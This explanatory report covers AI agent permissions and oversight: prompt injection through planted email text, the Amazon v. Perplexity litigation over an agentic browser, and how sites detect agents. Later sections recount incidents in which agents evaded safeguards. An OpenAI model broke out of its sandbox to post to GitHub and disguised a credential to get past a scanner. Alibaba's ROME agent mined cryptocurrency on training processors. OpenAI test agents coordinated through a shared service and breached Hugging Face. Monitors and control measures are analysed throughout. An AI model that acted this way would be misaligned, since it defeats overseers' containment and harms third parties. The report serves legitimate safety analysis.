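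OpenClaw became famous through Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents that Matt Schlicht launched on January 28, 2026. Schlicht said agents visited about every half hour to read and post, while humans could only watch. Posts about founding a union or inventing a private language alarmed many people, and a related cryptocurrency rose more than 1,800% in a day.

It is hard to tell how much of this the agents did on their own. At first the site had no way to check that a poster was an agent, and Reece Rogers, a journalist at Wired, posted there by hand. Other reporters traced prominent accounts to people with something to promote and found that humans had directed many of the posts. Even a post that no human dictated may only imitate the science fiction and forum chatter in a model's training data. The viral screenshots are therefore very weak evidence of what agents want. The owners' behavior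 is more informative, because they told a program with access to their computers to keep reading text from strangers.

Moltbook was also insecure. On January 31 the news site 404 Media reported that an open database let anyone take control of any agent's account. Researchers at the security firm Wiz then found an exposed key that gave full access to the site's data, including 1.5 million login tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. They also found that the site's 1.5 million agents belonged to only 17,000 people, an average of nearly 90 each. Schlicht had said he "didn't write one line of code" for the site, because an AI assistant built it. Moltbook fixed the holes, and Meta bought the site in March.

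### Which permission to remove

Anyone who could post on Moltbook could attempt prompt injection, the planted-text attack that OpenAI's red teamers had found in plugins. The same kind of attack can reach an assistant that reads its owner's mail, opens private files and sends messages. A stranger emails the owner and includes a request, addressed to any AI reading the message, to send last year's tax return to a certain address. When the owner asks for a summary of new mail, the model receives both requests as text in the same context and may act on both. If it does, it sends the tax return using only permissions the owner had granted, and the stranger doesn't need to steal a password.

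Simon Willison calls this combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out "the lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three breaks the attack, but the best one to remove here is the ability to send. The assistant needs the mail to do its job, and without the private files it can still leak the mailbox, which is private too. If it cannot send, it can still write drafts, which the owner sends after checking the address. A person reads perhaps ten drafts a day, so the owner is more likely to keep checking them than to check the fiftieth shell command before approving it.

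The restriction has to cover every way the assistant can send information out. An assistant that can still open web pages can put private information into a page request, so the owner would also have to block browsing or limit it to a few known sites. Limiting the assistant to drafts also doesn't protect the owner from a summary that a planted message has distorted.

Removing only the tools that look dangerous does little to stop attacks. Sidik and Rokach tested their safeguard, which hides or blocks tools that a task should not need, against 949 planted instructions in a standard set of simulated office and banking tasks. The attacks succeeded 90.3% of the time without the safeguard and 88.9% with it. The instructions were in mail and files that the agent had to read, and attacks of this kind can often use the same tools as the task.

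A better model may make the restriction less urgent. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 5.83% of attempts with Codex's automatic reviewer on, and in 19.03% with full access. Trajectory had prepared its attacks in advance against an older Claude model, whereas a real attacker can keep adjusting until one works. Sidik and Rokach used a DeepSeek model and different attacks, so their 90% is not directly comparable with these rates. But the gap is large enough that an OpenClaw user who switches to a cheaper model may greatly increase the risk without changing any permissions.

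### Taking access back

Between April and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 research papers and open-source systems that let users set their own permissions, and tried out five commercial agents, for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). Of the 21 systems, 12 try to save the user effort, for example by accepting rules in plain language or predicting them from the task. Twelve, including some of the same systems, enforce their rules through fixed software or the user's own decision, so no AI model has to judge each case. Eleven define their rules formally enough to check them mathematically. No system does all three, though Michael and Roesner see no technical reason why one could not.

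The commercial agents mostly offered a choice between constant prompts and an AI reviewer that the user could barely see or control. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking even when set to "Needs approval", and the logs showed that the software had marked the action as needing no approval. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail freely, though website owners may still object to such agents, as Amazon did to Perplexity's. Codex did better because its AI reviewer was off by default and users who turned it on could turn it off again, though only for all tools at once. These findings come from two researchers' trials of closed products that change every few weeks, so some details may be out of date.

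Revocation gets the least attention in the research. Only six of the 21 systems clearly let a user change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those six allow it only between sessions, which does little to help a user whose agent is already deleting an inbox. Most of the commercial agents did better, but Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, was an exception. Once a user had let it read or delete files in a folder, they could not withdraw the permission within that session, and reopening an old session restored the permission. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, the only permanent remedies were operating system controls, where available, or uninstalling the app.

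## Amazon v. Perplexity: the user agrees and the website refuses

A person can end an agent's access to their own files by uninstalling it. An account at an online store is more complicated, because the customer has the password but the store owns the servers. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported that Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity on November 4, 2025. Perplexity's agent shopped inside customers' Amazon accounts with the customers' agreement but without Amazon's.

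### What Comet does in a customer's account

Perplexity's Comet is an agentic browser, a web browser with a built-in agent that can click and type on pages. Judge Milan Smith (2026) explained how the agent, called the Assistant, works in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. Suppose a customer asks it to find a phone charger on Amazon. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the browser and sends it from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the browser carries them out. Amazon's servers exchange data only with the customer's own browser, which is already logged in.

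In November 2024, an earlier Perplexity feature was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed itself, according to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer. Amazon objected, and it says Perplexity agreed to keep agents out of the store until the two companies had settled terms. Comet's agent instead used the customer's own account, which gave Perplexity a much better argument that the customer was the one shopping.

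### What each side says

Amazon's main complaint was that Comet did not identify itself. A browser sends each website a short label, called a user-agent string, that names the software making the request. Kaba wrote that Comet's label made it look like Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity in August 2025 to identify the agent, Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked the agent. According to the letter, Perplexity released a version that got around the block within 24 hours. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the label in response.

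Amazon also raised security concerns, citing press reports that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection and phishing. The worry is reasonable, but Amazon had little evidence about its own store. Smith noted that only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and it wasn't Amazon's. Perplexity said that it had fixed the problems and that the expert could not fully reproduce them.

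Amazon's third complaint was that Comet made shopping worse. For example, it might miss the best price, and it did not offer to add a product to an existing delivery. Perplexity attributed Amazon's concern to advertising, saying that agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on the site, as quoted in The Indian Express's *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, Rufus. The commercial motive doesn't refute the security argument, because Amazon can be worried about both security and advertising.

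Perplexity argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. In court the company compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at checkout without anyone accusing Apple of entering Amazon's computers. Amazon replied that Safari does not decide what to do next. It compares agents instead to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants and accept that some will refuse them. That comparison suits Perplexity's 2024 feature better than Comet, which uses the customer's own account and is closer to a personal assistant borrowing the customer's login.

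### Authorisation, and why an agent strains it

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer and obtained information from it. Protected computers include those used in interstate commerce. Amazon also had to show that the access was "without authorization" or went beyond what Perplexity was authorised to do, and that it caused losses of at least $5,000 in a year.

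Authorisation here means permission to enter a computer system or part of it. The site owner normally gives that permission to the customer who holds the account, and the customer proves it with a password. If the customer asks a relative to log in and reorder dog food, the customer's right to pass that permission on comes into question only if the site owner objects.

The closest precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided in 2016. Power ran a website that gathered people's social media contacts in one place, and with its users' agreement it had messages sent to their Facebook friends. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop. The court accepted that Power could reasonably have taken the users' consent as permission at first, but held it liable for continuing after the letter. On that reasoning, a user's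 permission is enough until the site owner withdraws permission.

Amazon had sent such a letter, so the precedent seemed to favor it. But an agent complicates the comparison because the law assumes that some person did the accessing. With Comet, that could be the customer, who chose the task, or Perplexity, whose servers determined the clicks. Scale also matters, since a shop can ignore one relative with a borrowed password, but a popular agent may enter a very large number of accounts while one company's servers guide it in all of them.

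If the law always favoured the site owner and treated breaking a site's terms of service as unauthorised access, a customer could commit a federal crime by shopping with a browser the site prohibits. Those terms are long, and few customers read them.

### What the courts decided

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept Comet's agent out of users' Amazon accounts while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered those accounts with the user's permission "but without authorization by Amazon". *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, describes the central question as whether the user's consent was sufficient or the site's terms controlled. Chesney had earlier called it a close call. She refused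 Perplexity's request that Amazon post a $1 billion bond against Perplexity's possible losses, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold before it took effect.

On August 4 a three-judge panel cancelled the injunction. Smith, writing for the panel, concluded that Amazon would probably fail to show that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, and the Assistant is a tool, so either the customer or Perplexity had to be the one gaining access, and the panel decided it was the customer. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but that alone did not mean it had accessed Amazon's servers.

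Smith gave two further reasons for reading the law narrowly. The CFAA is primarily a criminal statute, so courts resolve real ambiguity in favour of the accused. And if Perplexity's access were illegal, its customers might be guilty of helping it, which he thought Congress was unlikely to have intended. The claim under California law failed for the same reason as the federal one.

The panel therefore did not decide whether Chesney was right that a customer's permission is not enough. Smith also left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the agent's actions under other laws, such as the law of torts (civil wrongs), and whether, on other facts, it might control an agent closely enough to count as entering Amazon's servers. He added that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service.

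The ruling depends heavily on where the software runs. Comet sends its requests from the customer's computer. ChatGPT's agent mode operates a browser on a remote computer, so OpenAI would find it harder to argue that only its customer had contacted the shop. A court could therefore treat two agents differently even if they bought the same charger at the same person's request. That makes the ruling a poor general rule about permission, even if it is a sensible reading of a hacking law.

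Others thought a wide reading would be dangerous. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supported Perplexity because journalists and researchers study online platforms with automated tools that volunteers allow into their accounts. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the lawyer Kieran McCarthy (2026) recalled calling Chesney's decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents. His criticism is fair as to the order's brevity, and the panel did fault its analysis of access. But *Power Ventures* supported Chesney's view of authorisation, and the court in that case had also assumed without discussion that the company accessed Facebook.

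### The case since August

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling. On September 10 the court left it in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). If Amazon can prove this, it may produce the different record that Smith had left room for. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that at a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable.

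The latest ruling narrowed the amended lawsuit but let Amazon proceed with its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads, as Eslinger (2026) reported on December 1 in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*. This means only that Amazon has described a claim well enough to continue. It has not yet proved anything, and no court has given a final judgment on whether a customer's permission can override a website's refusal.

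### How a website can refuse

Website owners who don't want to wait for a court have several technical options. The simplest is robots.txt, the file that OpenAI's browsing plugin obeyed in 2023. In August 2025 Amazon added six AI-related crawlers to its file, including ones from Meta, Google, Huawei and Mistral, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025). That November it added ChatGPT-User, which fetches live pages when a ChatGPT user asks a question.

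Even the owner of a small wiki can use robots.txt to refuse bots clearly, at almost no cost. But EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out that the file is not legally binding and bots can ignore it. A rule against a named agent also doesn't cover one that presents itself as Chrome. And a developer can argue that robots.txt doesn't apply to a browser acting for a person, because it isn't a crawler.

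Sites can also rely on the user-agent string, but any programmer can change it, so a hostile bot can identify itself as ChatGPT, and ChatGPT could identify itself as Safari. A cryptographic signature solves the first problem. The developer publishes a public key and keeps the matching secret key, which its software uses to sign each request. The signature normally covers the site's address and the time, so nobody can copy it and reuse it on another site or much later. The site checks the signature with the public key. If it is valid, the request came from someone who holds the secret key, and nobody has changed the signed parts on the way.

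Signed requests let a site admit agents it trusts and turn away impostors. A signature doesn't show whether the agent will behave well, whether a planted instruction has misled it, or whether the customer really asked for the purchase. An agent can also avoid being recognised by sending unsigned requests, like those from people's ordinary browsers. Signing is harder for a browser like Comet than for an agent in a data centre, because a secret key stored on millions of home computers won't stay secret. The developer would have to issue a separate key to each copy or sign requests on its own servers.

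Blocking is the only one of these methods that stops a request. A site can block by label, by network address or by behaviour, such as clicking faster than a person would. Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, on September 20, 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. In a pop-up, Amazon told customers that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon said Muse did not identify itself while browsing, so Amazon evidently detected it some other way.

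If Amazon's account is right, its first block on Comet lasted less than a day. An agent that uses a customer's browser and login looks much like the customer, so a site that tightens its detection will start to turn away real people, including some who rely on assistive software. Amazon can pay staff to keep adjusting its detection, but most website owners can't. Blocking also doesn't help against agents nobody has noticed, such as the test agents that reached government websites in 2026.

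### Should agents have to identify themselves?

Amazon demands that agents identify themselves. A broader proposal would require every agent to carry an identifier, which could name the developer, the particular agent and perhaps the person it works for, and give a contact who can shut it down. With such an identifier, the owner of the German wiki that OpenAI's agents filled with posts would have known whom to contact. Identifiers would also let a site refuse only some actions, for example by allowing an agent to compare prices but not to buy.

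If an agent carried the same identifier everywhere, its owner would lose some privacy, because websites could combine their records and follow the owner from one site to the next. Those records might include sensitive activity. According to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*, plaintiffs in a proposed class action against Perplexity used Comet for banking, medical research and questions about child custody, and allege that it recorded the sites they visited after they had switched tracking off. No court has tested the allegation yet, but an identifier that any site could read would spread this kind of information further. Identifying only the developer avoids most of the problem. Where a site needs to tell one user's agent from another's, it could receive an identifier that works only on that site.

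The harm to competition is harder to avoid. Smith noted that an honest label would allow Amazon to block the Assistant, so Perplexity was being asked to give a competitor the means to exclude it. A shop that can recognise every outside agent can refuse them all and leave customers with only its own. Large developers may be able to negotiate access, while a newcomer or an open-source project has less to offer. The Knight Institute's researchers would face a similar problem if they had to identify themselves to the platform they were investigating.

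These objections are stronger against an unlimited right to refuse agents than against requiring agents to identify themselves. A law could require agents to name their developer and still stop a dominant shop from excluding them just because they compete with it. Amazon would then have to show that a particular agent was insecure or harmful, and it would have had difficulty showing that about Comet on the evidence the appeals court saw. A small site that doesn't want automated visitors is a harder case. It has no customers whose permission could matter, and its owner shouldn't have to prove harm to keep agents out.

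## Compute and tools for unreleased models inside the laboratories

Amazon could see Comet in its store, and it could sue because a known company made it. Developers also run agents on unreleased models, using their own processors and networks. Outsiders usually learn what those agents did only if the developer publishes an account.

### Why developers use a model before releasing it

A new model is often the best programmer a laboratory has. An agent can write the code for an experiment, run it, read the results and start an improved version while the researcher sleeps. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that this is speeding up its work. Safety researchers also want the new models, both to study and to use as assistants, so a ban on internal use before release would slow their work too.

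In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on its internal use of AI in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" comes from a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI, and means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked with full autonomy.

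Anthropic measured all of this itself, from internal records such as Slack messages, and deciding who led a piece of work takes some judgement. The closest to an outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's data from August 12 to October 29. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it.

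METR's result makes it hard to dismiss Anthropic's figures as advertising, but it doesn't confirm the 26%, because METR measured the pace of progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that the models behind the speed-up were unreleased and finished training between July and October. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than they should need to.

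In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Work still has to wait for the slowest step, and human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder. This puts pressure on safety because the reviewers are the people who check the agents' work.

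### The model that posted to GitHub

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had built the model to work alone for very long periods and allowed limited, monitored use inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, described what had gone wrong.

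One failure came during an internal evaluation of an OpenAI model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to reduce the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the small model. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, the messaging service OpenAI uses internally, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox blocked outside access, but after an hour of trying, the model found a weakness in it and submitted the results publicly.

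The conflicting instructions partly excuse the model, since a new employee might also have wondered which to follow, but the blocked connection should have made the answer clear. Earlier models gave up on the GitHub submission when they could not find a way out of the sandbox. They stayed inside because they were less persistent and less able, which is the same reason OpenAI gave in 2021 for thinking WebGPT was safe.

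OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but some participants had already seen it. Six later record submissions cite it, and they cut the number of training steps from 3,030 to 2,890. One of them came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which found the submission and used its method while Prime Intellect was testing the model on the same benchmark. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have been worse off, but OpenAI could not take the idea back, and it would have had the same difficulty if the submission had contained a customer's data.

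In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions to its problem, and it tried to recover them even though they were private. A scanner, which checked only for text that looked like a credential, detected a login credential and blocked the first attempt. The model then disguised the credential to get past the scanner, and wrote openly, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing so. A monitor reading those comments could easily have caught it.

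OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to retain instructions better during long sessions, which had been a weakness. It also added a monitor that checks whole sessions, since earlier controls had checked only one action at a time, and made it easier for users to see what the model had done. OpenAI then recreated a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity, so it restored limited access.

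This is reasonable evidence of improvement but weak evidence that the model was safe to use again. OpenAI built the safeguards in response to these failures and then tested them on the same kind of failure, so they will probably work less well on a new kind. The company also gave no rates, and acknowledged that a replay does not always reproduce the original behaviour.

Some of the cases OpenAI graded "low severity" are uncomfortable. In one, every command on the machine had frozen, and the model issued an instruction that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop. It did no damage only because that command also timed out. In another, the model connected to other machines belonging to its user, then tried and failed to enter colleagues' machines, for no good reason. OpenAI seems to have graded these cases by their outcomes, and the first could have gone much worse on a machine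 doing important work.

The new monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false. That user wants the job finished and may have been waiting days for the result. But people seem to read requests that are rare, and OpenAI has been tuning the monitor to interrupt less often. A second person with no stake in the task would still be a better judge of whether to resume, at least when the monitor flags that the model may have crossed a security boundary.

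OpenAI took the incident as support for gradual release, which it had also argued for in 2023. The incident partly supports that approach, since limited use revealed the problem and OpenAI paused the model. But the limits on who could use the model did not confine the effects of its actions. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention by the model in the weeks after it came back, though in the same month agents in one of the company's hacking tests pooled their work and broke into Hugging Face.

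### ROME and the training processors

Processors are also worth stealing. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from a team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes how the team trained ROME, an open-source agent for programming and similar work. The team used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts, so the agent had to run real code on the team's servers many thousands of times.

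Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money. The researchers had noticed nothing in their training results, and they first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside intruder.

The alerts recurred at irregular times over several training runs. The team compared their times with its training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic. It had used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, and in one case it had opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let somebody control the server from there. None of this was part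 of the agent's assigned tasks or needed to complete them.

The press covered the incident in March 2026, and some of the coverage simplified the team's report. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) describes ROME's activity as ending when the alarms went off, but the team reported that violations recurred across runs before it understood the cause.

The reason for the mining is less clear. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* attributed it to the pursuit of a high score, but mining would not help an agent pass a programming test. Semafor mentioned convergent instrumental goals, an old warning that a capable system will seek things such as resources because they help with almost any goal. That explanation fits better, though a training session may last only minutes, which would leave the agent little time to spend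 the money.

The mining software may instead have come from the agent's programming tasks. The team drew these from more than 20,000 public code repositories, and an agent that installed a malicious package from one of them could have started a miner without any plan to earn money. The logs as the team describes them would also fit this explanation, but the team doesn't quote them. Nor does it state how much computing the owner of the processors lost, which would be the same whether or not the agent intended to mine. The report is good evidence that the agent's actions led to the mining, but much weaker evidence that the agent set out to mine.

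In response, the team trained the model on tasks with hidden security traps and examples of how to complete them safely. The researchers also added tighter restrictions, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). *Let It Flow* describes software that limits each sandbox's outgoing connections, but its account of the incident doesn't explain whether those limits were missing, badly set or ineffective at the time. Such limits matter more than the new training data, which makes an attempt less likely but doesn't block it. A miner has to report its results to a network to get paid, so blocking the connection makes mining pointless. Blocking connections would also work against a malicious package.

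### A hypothetical day with 30,000 agents

Suppose that 30,000 agents, about as many as Anthropic reported, run all day. Together they work 30,000 × 24 = 720,000 hours. If an agent does something unsanctioned once in every 100,000 hours of work, a rate chosen only for illustration, there would be about seven unsanctioned acts a day.

A single agent with that error rate would run for more than eleven years, on average, before doing anything wrong, and most people would call it very reliable. But a manager who increases the number of agents from 3,000 to 30,000 raises the expected number of incidents from fewer than one a day to seven, without changing any permissions. Deciding how many agents to run is therefore a decision about safety as well as budgets and productivity.

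Testing beforehand would probably not reveal the problem. If a team ran 100 agents for a day before approving wider use, the resulting 2,400 agent-hours would give it only about a 2% chance of seeing one such act. To be 95% confident that the rate was no worse than one per 100,000 agent-hours, it would need about 300,000 agent-hours without an incident. The full 30,000 agents would reach that total in ten hours. A laboratory may therefore be able to learn how often its agents misbehave only by using them at scale. This supports OpenAI's argument for learning from limited use, but it also means that the first days at a new scale are part of the test.

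The calculation assumes that incidents happen independently, which is optimistic for copies of one model. If a shared service fails and every agent reacts in the same bad way, months without incidents could be followed by hundreds in an hour. The average would be the same, but staff would find it much harder to respond.

Anthropic's real figures give some idea of the work involved. Its monitor checks every agent action on the company's internal platform before the action runs. According to Mint, Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. That comes to roughly 21,000 blocks in the month, or nearly 700 a day. This count can't replace the invented rate in the example, because some of the blocked actions were probably harmless and the monitor may have allowed some harmful ones.

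A second system scans transcripts afterwards. It flags about 100,000 a week for more automated review, and about 50 of the most serious go to human reviewers. Seven incidents a day, or about 50 a week, would fill the reviewers' entire list if the software ranked them all above every false alarm.

### Who sets an agent's budget

A compute budget limits how many processors an agent can use, how long it can run or how much it can spend. A company's leadership usually divides the processors among broad purposes, teams assign their share to particular jobs, and scheduling software allocates machines to those jobs. For ROME, one program managed up to tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, creating them, deciding which jobs to admit and allocating machines to them. Another program switched processors between running the agent and training it, so that few sat idle.

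Software like this tracks how much computing a job uses, but it generally can't tell what the computing is for. A processor mining cryptocurrency looks just as busy as one training a model. A budget would have capped Alibaba's losses, but the agent could still have mined within it, because the team had already assigned those processors to training.

A half-hour time limit would have prevented the GitHub post, since OpenAI's model needed an hour to get out of the sandbox, but it would also have defeated the purpose of a model built to work for days. A limit on blocked attempts might be more useful. Claude Code's auto mode already goes back to the user after three blocked actions in a row, and a similar rule could have ended the NanoGPT session while the model was still testing the sandbox. OpenAI did not list any cap on processors or running time among its conditions for bringing the model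 back.

Anthropic has published company-level figures showing that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety work. For research that AI itself drove, the share was about 12%. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports Anthropic's caution that computing is an imperfect measure of effort, because safety research can take a lot of staff time without needing many processors. The figures also don't show how long a particular agent may run or who can extend its time.

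The think tank IFP proposes that policymakers identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. A laboratory that crossed one would have an incentive to move compute and staff from that research into making automation safer or into new applications. The advantage is that no research has to slow down before it crosses a threshold. But someone has to notice when that happens, and the evidence is inside the laboratory.

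### What the published policies leave to teams

Anthropic already has a rule of this type in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage risks as its models become more capable. The policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote after METR published its findings that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, replied to the report without settling the question. He promised an analysis within weeks of where the company stood, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

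In February 2026 Anthropic concluded, on thin evidence, that the risk from its models automating research was very low. Its models had outgrown most of its tests of autonomy, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's own report, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He may be right, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold.

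A company-wide threshold also doesn't determine what an individual agent can access day to day. Anthropic has come closest to publishing rules for that in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026). By April, the company had realised that its internal use of agents had outgrown its usual methods of controlling access and monitoring. Its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, the protection that would have helped Alibaba most. Its most autonomous internal agents run in a sandbox or under a classifier like the one in auto mode.

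In the same post, Anthropic said it was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. So at the end of August, when about 30,000 agents were at work, an employee could still make that mistake.

Teams also keep a good deal of control over training environments, the tasks and simulated systems in which a model practises. In April Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month because staff were producing them faster than it could check them. It asked the people who had built each environment to test and repair it. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using, including broken tasks, configuration errors and tasks that rewarded cheating.

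The builders know the environment best, so it makes sense to ask them to repair it, but they also have the most to lose from a delay. Anthropic now requires every repaired environment to pass a new review before it returns to training. Even so, the company found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated checks as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer than necessary. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

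## OpenAI's test agents and the Hugging Face breach, May to July 2026

In late May 2026, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents getting online from environments that were supposed to keep them offline. The service the agents were using stayed up until July 4. A week later, agents being tested on their hacking ability used the rebuilt version of that service to break into Hugging Face, the platform where AI developers share models and data.

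### The connection inside the sandbox

OpenAI runs model-written code in sandboxes, which have no internet access for many training and testing tasks. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let the sandboxes contact Artifactory, a shared package service that fetched software from the internet for them.

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, this was meant to reduce direct contact with the outside world while keeping the sandboxes useful. Many jobs also used the same credential to log in to the service, which did not keep their activity separate, so agents meant to work alone could find traces of one another. Between May and July, agents exploited several flaws in the service, some previously unknown, to reach the internet and take control of the service itself.

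A stored set of approved packages would have been safer, as long as the machine holding it had no outside connection. But some tasks would have failed because they needed a package that nobody had thought to include.

### Warnings in May and June

On May 8, an agent in a training run was working on a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on Google Drive files the agent could not open. The agent tried and failed to get online through the package service. On May 12, another agent, missing a protein database file, left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it. From the next day on, other agents found notes there and added their own, using the service as a message board.

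Agents first reached the internet through the service on May 26, partly by using information from the board. The same day, other agents that had limited web access for their tasks found six Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed online and used them to create a repository on the platform and run a small program there. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July breach, which happened more than six weeks later.

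At about this time, the internal team saw several cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI doesn't say whom the team told or why the information did not reach those leaders. The team may have seen the behavior as ordinary reward hacking, which OpenAI's researchers deal with all the time.

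A second warning came during tests on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. On June 26, agents in one of these tests gained administrator control of the package service. The next day, a security tool detected unusual scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

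The agents were scanning OpenAI's own research network, which was not their target. Scanning a network is fairly normal in a hacking test, which may be why people at OpenAI were not more worried. By the end of June, they had noticed the board at least twice.

### The restart

On July 4 the agents' traffic knocked the package service out. Responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other changes the next day, and took the service offline. They removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the known route to administrator control and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. They brought a rebuilt service online on July 6, which also wiped the message board. Hacking tests resumed on July 7. (OpenAI's blog post lists the rebuild under July 8, but its technical report gives the earlier date.)

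The restart was OpenAI's best chance to prevent the breach. The responders knew that agents had taken over a server, and they closed the hole and restored the service, much as they would have after a human intrusion. But this time OpenAI was about to launch tens of thousands more agents, give them the same kind of task and connect them to the same kind of service.

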